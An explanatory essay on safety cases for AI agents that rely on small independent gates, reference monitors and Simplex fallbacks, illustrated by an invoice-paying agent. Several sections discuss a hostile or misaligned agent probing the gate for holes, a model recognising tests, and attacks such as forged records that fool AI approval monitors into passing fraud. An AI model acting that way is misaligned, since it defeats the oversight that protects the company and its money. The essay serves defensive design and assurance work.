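# Safety cases that rest on a few enforced conditions instead of on the quality of the AI model

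## What does it mean to rest a safety case on a few enforced conditions?

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, cars and oil platforms, and some AI developers now provide for them in their safety policies. A safety case for a system that contains an AI model can rest on evidence that the model behaves well, or it can depend as little as possible on the model's behaviour. To write the second kind, engineers choose a few conditions, which are short, readable rules about what the system may do, and have a separate, much simpler component enforce them. They then argue that the system is acceptably safe as long as the conditions hold, whatever the model does.

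Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal start of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil followed with regulations in 1992 that put into force some of the main recommendations of the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, according to the British safety regulator's review of its own rules (HSE, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995).

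A safety case has three parts. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is what people have observed, measured or tried out. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claims. It is usually a tree, with one top claim, a few subclaims that together establish it, and evidence at the bottom. People tend to skip the argument. Feakins and colleagues, who come to AI from safety engineering, point to a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Test results might well support that claim, but somebody has to write down why, because a model that failed a set of hacking exercises might still succeed at an attack that nobody thought to include.

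### The dependability and trustworthiness perspectives

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish two ways to build such an argument when part of the system is an AI model. From the trustworthiness perspective, developers seek assurance in the model itself. They train it carefully, fine-tune it, add internal guardrails, examine it with automated tools, and then claim, based on that work, that it behaves acceptably. From the dependability perspective, developers put simpler systems around the model to guard it and seek assurance in those guards. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the labels are a little arbitrary, since "trustworthy" and "dependable" mean the same thing in their field.

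Bloomfield and Rushby prefer guards because of what assurance requires. They call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them only at a very low stated rate, such as once in a million demands. For flight-control software, engineers reach such numbers by understanding almost everything about how the design works, because no feasible amount of testing would be enough on its own. Nobody understands a large trained model that well, since its developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment over a finite set of examples, and its inner workings stay opaque. So for the model, Bloomfield and Rushby give up on fault avoidance, which means building a component that has no relevant faults. They turn instead to fault tolerance, which means accepting that the model will sometimes be wrong and arranging for something else to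 catch the error before it does harm.

Builders of critical systems have long had to use commercial software whose history they could not inspect (called "software of uncertain pedigree"), and they dealt with it in much the same way.

The two perspectives are the ends of a spectrum, which runs from pure dependability cases that take no "credit" for the model's own good behaviour to pure trustworthiness cases that take full credit. The more credit a case takes, the more of its argument would fail if the model behaved badly. Many systems have to fall somewhere in between. A guard for a driverless car, for example, needs to know where the other cars are, which is hard to do without machine learning, so the guard itself contains a model for which the case must take some credit. Bloomfield and Rushby's solution is to add further layers of guards, each simpler than or at least different from the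 one before, until engineers can assure the last one by conventional means. They think both perspectives have merit when carried out well, but they complain that practitioners on the trustworthiness side often fail to assess realistically what harm could follow and how confident one needs to be of preventing it.

### An agent that pays invoices

An invented example shows the difference. A company gives an AI agent (a language model that can operate software tools) the job of paying its suppliers. The agent handles 100,000 invoices a year, about 400 every working day, and pays them from an account that holds $5 million. The company sets three conditions:

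1. The payee is on a list that only people can change.
2. No payment above $10,000 goes out without a human signature.
3. The agent can reach the bank only through the gate.

The gate is a small program that checks each payment the agent proposes against the first two conditions, then either passes it to the bank or refuses it. A refused payment stays unpaid and waits for a clerk. This is the fallback, the simple behaviour that takes over when the gate refuses an action. The third condition, usually called "no bypass", is a fact about how the company has connected its systems, and the gate cannot verify it by looking at a payment. The first two conditions are worthless if the agent can send payments to the bank without going through the gate.

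The company could argue that the agent sent only two payments in 100,000 to the wrong party in trials, and that the same rate will hold in use. This argument relies entirely on the model's behavior. The company could instead argue that no payment can go to a party off the list because the gate would refuse it, which would be true however the model behaved. A sensible company might well combine the two arguments, using the gate to cover theft by outsiders and the trial results to cover lesser errors such as paying a supplier twice. Its case would then lie somewhere in the middle of the spectrum.

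The gate can support its part of the safety case only if the conditions are readable, the gate is independent of the model, and something enforces the outcome.

The rule must be readable by both people and machines. The finance director should be able to read it and tell whether it is the rule she wants, since a clear rule can still be the wrong one. A machine must also be able to check whether a payment meets the rule from the facts at hand, which here are an account number, an amount and a signature. The finance director can understand "Pay no suspicious invoice", but the gate could apply it only with the help of another model's judgement, and then the company would need a safety case for that model.

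Independence is easy to lose by accident. The gate should not run on the agent's own model or load its settings from files the agent can edit. Less obviously, it also needs its own source of facts. If the agent fills in a "manager has approved" field on a form and the gate just reads that field, the second condition depends on the agent's accuracy and honesty, even though the gate contains no AI. The gate has to verify the manager's signature itself, against a key the agent has never held.

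Enforcement means that the forbidden payment does not happen. An instruction telling the agent to stay under $10,000 does not count, because compliance then depends on the model. A report the next morning listing the payments that broke the rule is worth having, but it does not count either, because the money has already gone.

### The reference monitor

Computer security worked out the requirements for a gate like this more than fifty years ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that one of them might be hostile and free to run any program he liked. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a solution around the "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements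 for it:

- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter the mechanism can make it permit anything.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Textbooks now often list four, with "cannot be bypassed" as a requirement of its own beside "always invoked".

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a decent but limited reference monitor. But the program had to call the operating system to do input or output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could itself count as the monitor, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions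 it fails the requirement on size. It was not tamper-proof either, since several teams had already broken in.

The requirements stay almost the same when an AI model takes the place of the hostile user. The designer of a gate need not ask whether the model is well-behaved, just as Anderson never asked whether a given user was hostile. Recent work on AI agents adopts this idea. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor of this kind keeps a system within its rules. The proof assumes that the monitor intercepts the agent's effects on the world and that the software correctly extracts from each effect what the agent is doing, but it assumes nothing about how the language model behaves. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) likewise separates an untrusted proposer of actions from a trusted decision about whether to carry them out. It also points out that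 a reference monitor takes its policy as an input. The concept specifies where the decision is made and how to protect it, but not what the rules should be.

The fallback, by contrast, comes from runtime assurance, a technique for control systems. An unverified controller runs the machine as long as a trusted monitor detects that the machine is within a safe envelope, and an assured controller is ready to take over if it isn't.

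Security designers try to keep the protective part of a system as small and simple as possible, a principle they call "economy of mechanism." They do this mainly because a flaw that lets someone bypass a check does not show up in ordinary use. People have to find it by reading the code line by line, which they can do only when there is not much code. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same practice in safety engineering, where designers separate the parts that control hazards from the parts that do the system's everyday work, and then protect the hazard controls from the rest.

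### The safety case for the invoice agent

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. The name adapts "trusted computing base", a term that goes back to Rushby's earlier work on secure computer systems. A part belongs to the trusted base if its failure could break the claim, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it. Anderson concluded that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards as the monitor. If the finance department keeps an old script that pays salaries directly through the bank's interface, and the agent can start that script, then the script is part of the trusted base and the third condition is false.

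The company's safety case fits on a page.

- Top claim: the agent's payments are acceptably safe, because whatever the agent proposes, its payments go only to listed payees, and none above $10,000 goes out without a human signature.
- Subclaim A: every payment that the agent starts passes through the gate. Evidence: the bank accepts instructions only with a credential that sits on the gate's machine; network rules block the agent's other routes; each day a clerk compares the bank's records with the gate's.
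- Subclaim B: the gate refuses every payment that breaks condition 1 or condition 2. Evidence: two engineers have read all of its few hundred lines, and tests exercise every branch.
- Subclaim C: the agent cannot alter the gate, the payee list or the signing keys. Evidence: the access permissions on each, and a review of who can change them.
- Subclaim D: the company can accept the losses that remain possible. Evidence: an analysis of hazards that the finance director has approved.

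A brings every payment to the gate, B determines what happens to it there, and C keeps A and B true while the agent runs. None of them refers to how well the agent reads invoices. D is needed because the conditions are about payees and amounts, while the top claim is about safety. D is also the subclaim most likely to be wrong. Under these conditions, 500 payments of exactly $10,000 to listed suppliers would empty the account without a single signature. Bloomfield and Rushby think that the assumptions about the outside world that underlie a system's requirements are often the most fault-prone part of the engineering effort.

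Subclaim B takes more work to establish than it seems. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's scheme, engineers have to show that the gate's specification matches the conditions, that the code matches the specification, and that anything else in the program is harmless. The third check is needed when, for example, someone installs a whole software library to use one function.

| Part of the system | In the trusted base? | Reason |
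|---|---|---|
| The gate's code | Yes | One wrong comparison lets a bad payment through |
| The machine and operating system under the gate | Yes | Whoever controls them can change the gate |
| The payee list and the people who edit it | Yes | A false entry turns theft into a permitted payment |
| The signers and their keys | Yes | The gate can verify a signature, but not that the signer read the invoice |
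| The bank's credential check and the network rules | Yes | No bypass depends on them |
| The model, its training and its instructions | No | The gate checks the payment, however it came about |
| The invoices that the agent reads | No | A forged invoice can change only what the agent proposes |
| The agent's own reports of its work | No | The gate does not use them |

The trusted base is much bigger than the gate. Anderson said that the reference monitor does not cover user identification, physical security, communications or faulty hardware, and the invoice company has to assume that these are in order too. The company's few hundred lines of code probably run on an operating system far larger than the one Anderson rejected for its size. The usual remedy is to build on components with a long record. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the mechanisms that keep the parts of a system properly separate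 are among the hardest engineering problems in computer science, and they advise against home-made ones. Two rows of the table also depend partly on people, and a manager who has to sign sixty payments in a morning is a weak safeguard.

In return, the company can replace the model and keep its safety case, but only if the evidence for subclaim C did not depend on the old model's inability to break in. If the engineers concluded that the gate was tamper-proof because they saw the agent try and fail to tamper with it, they relied on the model's limitations without recording that assumption, and a more capable model could succeed.

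## Why not rely on testing a good model, and what does a simple independent check add?

When the possible errors are small, a company with a very good model can leave out the gate and use test results in its safety case to show that harmful errors are rare. If the invoice company can tolerate one misdirected payment in a thousand, a few thousand trial invoices without an error will provide most of the evidence it needs. But the amount of testing required grows in proportion to the reliability the company wants to show, and for serious harms it soon becomes impossible.

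### The arithmetic of testing

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the rule that if a system has run for n hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is about one half. A short calculation gives the same answer if we assume that the system fails at a constant hourly rate and that every rate seemed equally likely before the test. After n hours without a failure, the chance of m more is then n / (n + m), which is one half when m equals n and 1 in 11 when m is ten times n.

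Regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the combined operating life of all commercial aircraft of one type. That life is 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the tolerable rate is about one failure in a billion hours. To have a 50% chance that a system will run for a billion hours without failure, a manufacturer would first need to see it run for a billion hours without failure, which would take about 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Butler and Finelli at NASA also concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that statistical testing cannot measure the reliability of software on which lives depend.

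The invoice company's target is easier, but still hard to meet. Suppose it wants no more than one theft per million payments. At 100,000 invoices a year, it would need ten years without a theft to have even odds of going another ten without one. It would replace the model several times in that time, and the record would have to start again with each new model.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the hours or payments count as evidence only if testers draw their cases at random from the real mix of work, reproduce the real environment, and can reliably tell success from failure. If the agent pays an invoice to the wrong party and nobody notices, the payment is recorded as a success. The extrapolation also assumes that the future will be like the past. That is a poor assumption when outsiders are trying to steal the money, because they will change their methods once the old ones stop working.

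### What prior confidence adds

Aircraft meet the standard of one failure in a billion hours, and their safety record supports this. Their makers achieve it because they study the design first, so they already know something about the aircraft's safety when testing begins.

Suppose the engineers are 95% confident that there are no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby say that after n hours without a failure, the engineers can expect about 10n more. This estimate comes from conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a degree of belief and updates it on evidence. The method is conservative because it assumes the worst value the evidence allows for anything the engineers don't know.

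The engineers think there is a 95% chance that the software will never fail, and a 5% chance that it contains faults and fails at some unknown rate. The worst rate is low enough for the faults to go unnoticed in the first n hours but high enough for them to show up in the next 10n. Even if faulty software would fail at this rate, the chance of another 10n hours without a failure is about 96%, compared with 9% for engineers who knew nothing beforehand. If the engineers had been only 50% confident at the start, it would be about 60%. So most of the assurance comes from the initial 95%, and the testing adds little.

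Engineers can also gather the evidence in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new system might run for only 100,000 hours in total in its first year. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing are enough for that year, and a failure-free first year then counts as evidence for the second. Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when confidence was justified from the start, though he notes that the earliest users bear more of the risk.

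Nobody has a good way to reach the initial 95% for a learned model, because its inner workings are still too opaque. Researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to particular concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this work is still some way from providing the understanding needed for assurance.

Testers often already know that the model has faults. The invoice agent sent two payments in 100,000 to the wrong party during its trials, so the probability that it has no faults is zero and the tenfold multiplier no longer applies. The company can then only count failures, which may be adequate for lesser errors but not for the theft of the whole account.

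### A second channel that may be perfect

Prior confidence is much easier to justify for the gate, because it has only a few hundred lines of code and engineers can read them all. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* how much a component like this adds to a less reliable one.

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software and does a good deal else, such as testing its own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act). The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and needs no software. Engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults, though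 a regulator would want to attach a probability to that claim.

Littlewood and Rushby call such a component "possibly perfect". A perfect component, in their sense, never fails in the critical way, however long it runs. This is a narrower claim than correctness, because a gate with error messages full of mistakes is still perfect if it never lets a forbidden payment through. A mathematical proof that the code matches its specification does not establish perfection, because the specification may be wrong.

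Either the complex component, A, or the simple one, B, can keep the system safe on its own. The probability that A fails on a randomly selected demand is *a*, and the probability that B is not perfect is *b*.

1. If A handles the demand properly, the system does not fail.
2. If B is perfect, the system does not fail, whatever A does.
3. So the system can fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about this case, which is that an imperfect B fails every time that A fails.
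4. The probability of system failure is therefore no greater than the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
5. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, and has nothing to do with the demand that happens to arrive today. Somebody who already knows *a* learns nothing more about A's chances on this demand by hearing that B has a fault somewhere. The two events are independent, so their joint probability is *a* × *b*.

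If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

Step 5 does not work for two complex components that each fail occasionally. If A has just failed, the demand was probably a hard one, so B is more likely to fail on it too. The probability that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus a term for how far the same demands are difficult for both. Assessors have no good way to estimate that term for a particular system, but they don't need it when B is possibly perfect.

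The result applies to the invoice company if we count A as failing whenever the agent proposes a payment that breaks the conditions, and treat the gate as B. If the agent does this once in 1,000 invoices, it makes 100 forbidden proposals a year, and under the bound, on average, at most one of them gets through each year. There is a 99% chance that the gate has no hole and no forbidden payment ever gets through, and a 1% chance that it has a hole and all 100 could get through, so the average does not describe what would happen at any actual company.

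Evidence for a small *b* includes a precise specification, a formal proof that the code meets it, and a clean test record. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* also considers the operating record of earlier, similar systems as evidence. Littlewood and Rushby think that values from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 10,000 are credible, and they chose 1 in 100 for their example because nobody had experience of assessing such a number. They hold that if a test finds even one critical failure in the finished component, the engineers must give up the claim that *b* is small and replace the component entirely.

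### When the same mistake affects both

The product *a* × *b* is correct if the assessor knows *a* and *b*. In practice, assessors have only beliefs about these values, and the same doubt can affect both beliefs.

Suppose the assessors think there is a 1% chance that the company misunderstood what had to be prevented. If it did, the agent fails on 1 demand in 10 and the gate is certainly imperfect. If it did not, both are flawless. On average, the agent then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and the probability that the gate is imperfect is 1 in 100, as before. But the system now fails on 1 demand in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, because the gate is imperfect whenever the agent fails and so adds nothing.

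Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Littlewood and Rushby argue that shared causes are the only good reason for an assessor's beliefs about the two components to depend on each other, and they propose accounting for these causes with a separate probability. If C is the probability that some fault common to both components makes the system certain to fail, the bound becomes C + (1 − C) × *a* × *b*. With C at 1 in 100,000 and the other numbers as before, the bound is about 2 in 100,000.

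As *a* and *b* shrink, C soon makes up most of the bound. If the engineers improved both *a* and *b* to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the whole bound would stay just above 1 in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a common-cause probability below 1 in 100,000, on the view that some doubt about the top-level requirements always remains. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that smaller values might be plausible for a simple pair of components, but they use the guidance figure so that C can also cover any remaining dependence between the assessors' beliefs.

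They also report a method, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that does not assume independence. Assessors who are 95% confident that *a* is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident of the same for *b*, can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. The result is a level of confidence in a bound, which is less useful than a failure probability. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues continue this work in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, with a "quasi-perfect" component. They too start by observing that the product bound handles dependence between failures but not dependence between beliefs.

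Common causes of failure can be hard to spot in a design whose parts look independent. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe, then landed safely in Amsterdam. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used the output of whichever one it rated healthier. The selected computer was producing the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A separate device that monitored fuel levels did generate a warning, but the flight warning computer was designed to ignore that device unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby trace both failures to the same mistaken idea about how to tell whether a fuel computer is healthy, which was in the requirements for both the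 fuel computers and the warning computer.

### A model that looks for holes in the gate

The bound of 1 in 100,000 is for a randomly selected demand. Emergencies in a nuclear reactor aren't chosen to exploit weaknesses in its shutdown system, but an AI agent might choose actions that exploit weaknesses in the gate, either because an outsider has taken control of the agent or because it is pursuing an aim that the gate obstructs.

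In that case the first factor, *a*, disappears. It was the rate at which the agent makes forbidden proposals in ordinary work, but an agent that wants to make one can do so at any time. Step 3 of the derivation, which seemed very pessimistic, becomes a fair description. An imperfect gate might let through only one peculiar kind of payment in a million, but an agent that finds the flaw will propose exactly that kind. The bound is then *b* alone, or 1 in 100, plus whatever the company has set aside for C.

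This is a thousand times worse than the figure for random demands, and a company would be wrong to quote the better figure for theft by its own agent. The remaining 1 in 100 is still useful because it does not grow with the number of attempts. If the gate is perfect, every forbidden payment fails, however many times the agent tries. A gate that uses a second AI model to judge each payment might wrongly approve 1 forbidden payment in 100. If its errors are independent, an agent that makes 400 attempts, one day's worth of invoices, has a 98% chance of getting at least one through.

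A million random test payments give little evidence about whether the check has a hole that opens for one unusual input. A proof or a complete reading of the code covers unusual inputs as well, and the guarantees in the next section, which hold whatever the model does, depend on one or the other. Reducing *b* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 cuts the risk from a hostile agent a hundredfold, while halving the agent's ordinary error rate does not change that risk.

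Someone who trusts the model more could fairly reply that its developers trained it not to attack gates, so the company should multiply the bound by the probability that it attacks them anyway. If that probability is 1 in 10, the bound improves to 1 in 1,000. This is legitimate as long as the company says that it is relying on the model's behaviour. It then needs evidence for the 1 in 10, and ordinary test results are weak evidence about a model that could recognise a test.

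### Programs that fail together

When no simple gate is available, people add a second complex system and hope it will make different mistakes. Software engineers tried this long before language models, with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output.

The plan works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in a 1984 experiment, published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To be accepted, a program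 had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of another version they had good reason to trust.

Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

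About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. One part of the task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. An earlier experiment had already exposed the ambiguities in the specification, so the specification did not cause the faults. Programs from both universities shared faults, even though the programmers worked on opposite sides of the country. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as the others.

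Knight and Leveson limited their conclusions. They had tested only one problem, and the programs were short, from 327 to 1,004 lines. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence would predict, not that it is useless. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done. Littlewood and Rushby read the evidence similarly. Separately written versions help on average, but nobody can say how much they help in a particular system.

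Butler and Finelli showed that, at the highest levels of reliability, even a longer experiment can't establish that a given pair of programs almost never fails together. That would take as much testing as establishing that one very reliable program almost never fails.

The question has come up again now that programs take little effort to write. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started using language models to produce many versions from one specification. Versions from a single language model are presumably less independent than versions written by 27 students at two universities, since they all come from the same training.

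### AI monitors that fail together

Some designers now use several AI models as the gate and let them vote on each action. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) built such a panel for agents that change cloud computing settings. They select validators from different model families and give them different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Unless they have evidence otherwise, they treat failures of validators from the same family as highly or even perfectly correlated. In a test of their own prototype on 500 invented scenarios, a single validator approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. But the validators all read the same proposal and record of evidence, so a false record could mislead many of them at once, although each can also have its own view of the system's state.

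*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) measured this effect on a task much like the invoice company's. An agent proposes a payment, and monitors check it against three records: the supplier's invoice, the company's own vendor record and the supplier's web portal. Each monitor reads only one record. The main pool had twelve monitors, made by pairing each of four small language models from different developers with each of the three records. Zanolini attacked the monitors both to get a fraudulent payment approved and to get a correct one blocked, and recorded which monitors failed together each time. He fixed the main predictions in advance.

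The record a monitor read mattered a great deal, and the model it ran on hardly mattered. Every attack that reliably got monitors to approve a fraud affected only the readers of one record. How often two monitors failed together under attack correlated strongly with whether they read the same record (a rank correlation of about 0.70) and hardly at all with whether they shared a model family (0.01). Zanolini also tried Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, without fixing predictions in advance. These much stronger models resisted nearly every attempt at persuasion, but they too were wrong when the record they checked the payment against was false.

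Wrongly blocked payments, by contrast, depended on how easily a particular model could be misled, and they were spread across all three records. From these two patterns, Zanolini derives a condition for when any approval rule can both stop every fraud and pass every correct payment. Whenever an attacker could fool one group of monitors into approving a bad payment and another group into blocking a good one, the two groups together must leave out at least one monitor.

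For example, suppose there are three monitors, each checking a different record. If an attacker blocks a good payment by fooling the second and third monitors, only the first approves it. If another attacker forges the first record, only the first monitor approves a fraudulent payment. The gate receives the same votes in both cases, so no rule based on those votes can tell the good payment from the fraudulent one.

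If each fraud can corrupt only one record, a simple rule is safe: pay only when the approving monitors have read at least two different records. On new data, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote-counting rule, which gave more weight to monitors that had performed better, blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety, with about 1 fraud in 1,000 approved. A simple majority vote blocked 57%.

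However, Zanolini's worst-case prediction failed. He had predicted that the twelve monitors would satisfy the condition under every attack, but under one attack the only monitors still approving were ones that read the invoice. No rule over those twelve could have handled both that attack and a forged invoice. He reports this as a negative result, as he had committed to do. When he added a thirteenth monitor, a plain program that compares the payment with the vendor record and that nobody can persuade, the condition held again for all the attacks he had measured in that study.

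This evidence all comes from one invented payment task, and the failed attacks don't show that other attacks would fail. Zanolini concedes that if all three records were structured tables, three plain programs would be enough, without any AI monitor. AI monitors are useful where the evidence is an e-mail or a web page, or where the action has no fields to compare. Frontier developers, who layer several model-based safeguards, mostly face such cases.

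### What "independent" has to mean

Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to validate that two components fail independently, though testing can provide modest confidence that they do and can reveal that they don't. An engineer who calls a check independent should therefore be able to say what it does not share with the component it checks.

The first is information. The invoice company's gate compares the payee with a list that only people can change, but that list can still depend on the same source as the agent. Suppose an e-mail in a supplier's name says that its bank account has changed, and a clerk copies the new number into the list. If the e-mail is forged, the agent and the gate now rely on the same false document, and the gate will approve a payment to the thief. The clerk has to confirm the number another way, such as by calling the supplier on a phone number the company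 already had. Zanolini likewise notes that two records drawn from one upstream feed count as a single record.

The check should also use a different mechanism from the agent. A program that compares account numbers cannot misread a sentence, so it does not share the agent's typical errors. A second language model might share them, even if it comes from another developer, but it can still be useful in front of the gate. Nuclear plants often have an intermediate system that keeps the reactor within safe limits, so that the final shutdown system rarely has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same arrangement for AI. The intermediate layer can contain a model because the safety claim does not rest on that layer. It is meant to make the last layer's crude interventions rare enough for people to tolerate.

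Third, a separate team should own the gate. If the team that runs the agent can also edit the gate, a stolen password or pressure to clear a backlog of invoices can disable both at once. Separate control prevents this, although separate teams can still make the same mistakes, as the 27 programs show. The gate's owner should also make sure that its refusals are final. On the A340, the fuel-level monitor had its own measurements and worked correctly, but another computer decided whether to pass on its warning.

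The agent and the gate will still share some sources of error. The company has only one finance director to approve the conditions, and if she has misunderstood the risk, the agent's instructions and the gate will probably both reflect her misunderstanding. That possibility belongs in C, and the company cannot reduce it by testing the agent or proving the gate's code correct.

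## How can a safety guarantee hold whatever the model does?

When the invoice gate blocks a payment, the payment can wait for a clerk without harm. A moving machine such as an aircraft still needs a command after its gate blocks one, and if the gate acts too late, no command can keep the machine safe. Control engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to address this problem. Its safety argument assumes nothing about how well the main controller behaves, and recent proofs about AI systems extend that argument.

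### The Simplex architecture

Simplex started as a way to replace software in a plant without shutting it down. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi wanted engineers to be able to install new modules safely in a running system, even if the modules contained errors (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the design to a vapour deposition system of the kind chip makers use (*The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, 1998).

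Simplex is a form of runtime assurance. It pairs a capable but unverified controller, which today may well be a neural network, with a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified will keep the machine safe if it takes over in time. The gate, or decision module, determines at every step which controller's command reaches the machine.

The hard part is getting the fallback to take over in time. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slide summary of Sha's main article on Simplex, points out that a driver cannot avoid a wall by braking just before the car hits it. So engineers first work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the machine within its conditions. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as it can. From speed v, with maximum deceleration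 a, the rover needs v²/2a to stop. At 10 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres, so the rover is recoverable as long as the nearest obstacle is farther away than that.

Suppose an obstacle is 10.5 metres ahead. One step then goes as follows:

1. The capable controller proposes a command, such as holding the speed for the next tenth of a second.
2. The gate predicts the state that would result. The rover would be 9.5 metres from the obstacle and still moving at 10 metres per second.
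3. If the predicted state were recoverable, the gate would pass the command.
4. The rover would need 10 metres and have only 9.5, so the gate refuses the command and the fallback brakes now, with half a metre to spare.

The guarantee follows by induction. The machine starts in a recoverable state. Every command that the gate passes keeps it in one, and so does every command from the fallback, because that is how the engineers defined the region. The machine is therefore always in a recoverable state, and no recoverable state breaks a condition. This argument doesn't depend on what the capable controller does, so the guarantee holds however badly that controller performs.

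The guarantee does depend on the gate's prediction, which Phan and colleagues describe several ways to make. The gate can simulate one step if the machine is predictable, or compute every state the machine might reach if it is not. It can also use a smaller recoverable region, reduced by the farthest the machine could move in one step. For some simple systems, engineers can calculate the recoverable region mathematically. For others, such as certain chemical processes, Foo notes that nobody has a precise model and engineers may have to find the region by experiment. In that case, the guarantee is no more reliable than the experiments.

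### Why the fallback should be simple

Sha's 2001 article starts from three postulates about software. The first is that complexity leads to bugs. The second is that some bugs are harder to find than others, so programmers find the obvious ones quickly but may never find the last few. The third is that every budget is finite, so a team that writes three versions of a program can put only a third of its effort into each. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's own, expresses these ideas as a formula. The probability that a program runs for a time t without failing is e^(−kCt/E), where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort that went into it, and k is a constant.

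Suppose a team puts all its effort into one program, which then fails once in ten years on average. The formula gives the program a 90% chance of running for a year without failing. If the team instead splits that effort among three versions and the system follows the majority, the chance falls to 83%, even if the versions fail independently. But if the team spends half its effort on the program and half on a backup one tenth as complex, the chance that at least one of the two gets through the year is 99.6%.

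This is only one formula that fits the postulates. Under this formula, three independent versions do better than a single program once that program has more than about a 96% chance of surviving, although the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were far from independent. The simple backup does better than three versions at every survival probability, but this assumes that the check for when to use the backup never makes a mistake, which Sha himself thought hard to achieve in practice.

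The backup can be simple because it does less. Sha illustrates this with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later restatement of the argument. A programmer has a slow sorting program that she has proved correct and a fast one that she can't verify. She writes a small verified program that lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final list is correct no matter what did the fast sorting, and Sha adds that this could even be a human.

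A gate on a machine often can't check a command in this way, because it may be impossible to determine whether a steering command is correct. In Sha's solution, the gate rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows the rest, because executing a command of unknown quality is safe as long as the machine can still recover afterwards.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software that Boeing developed for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which airlines had flown for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

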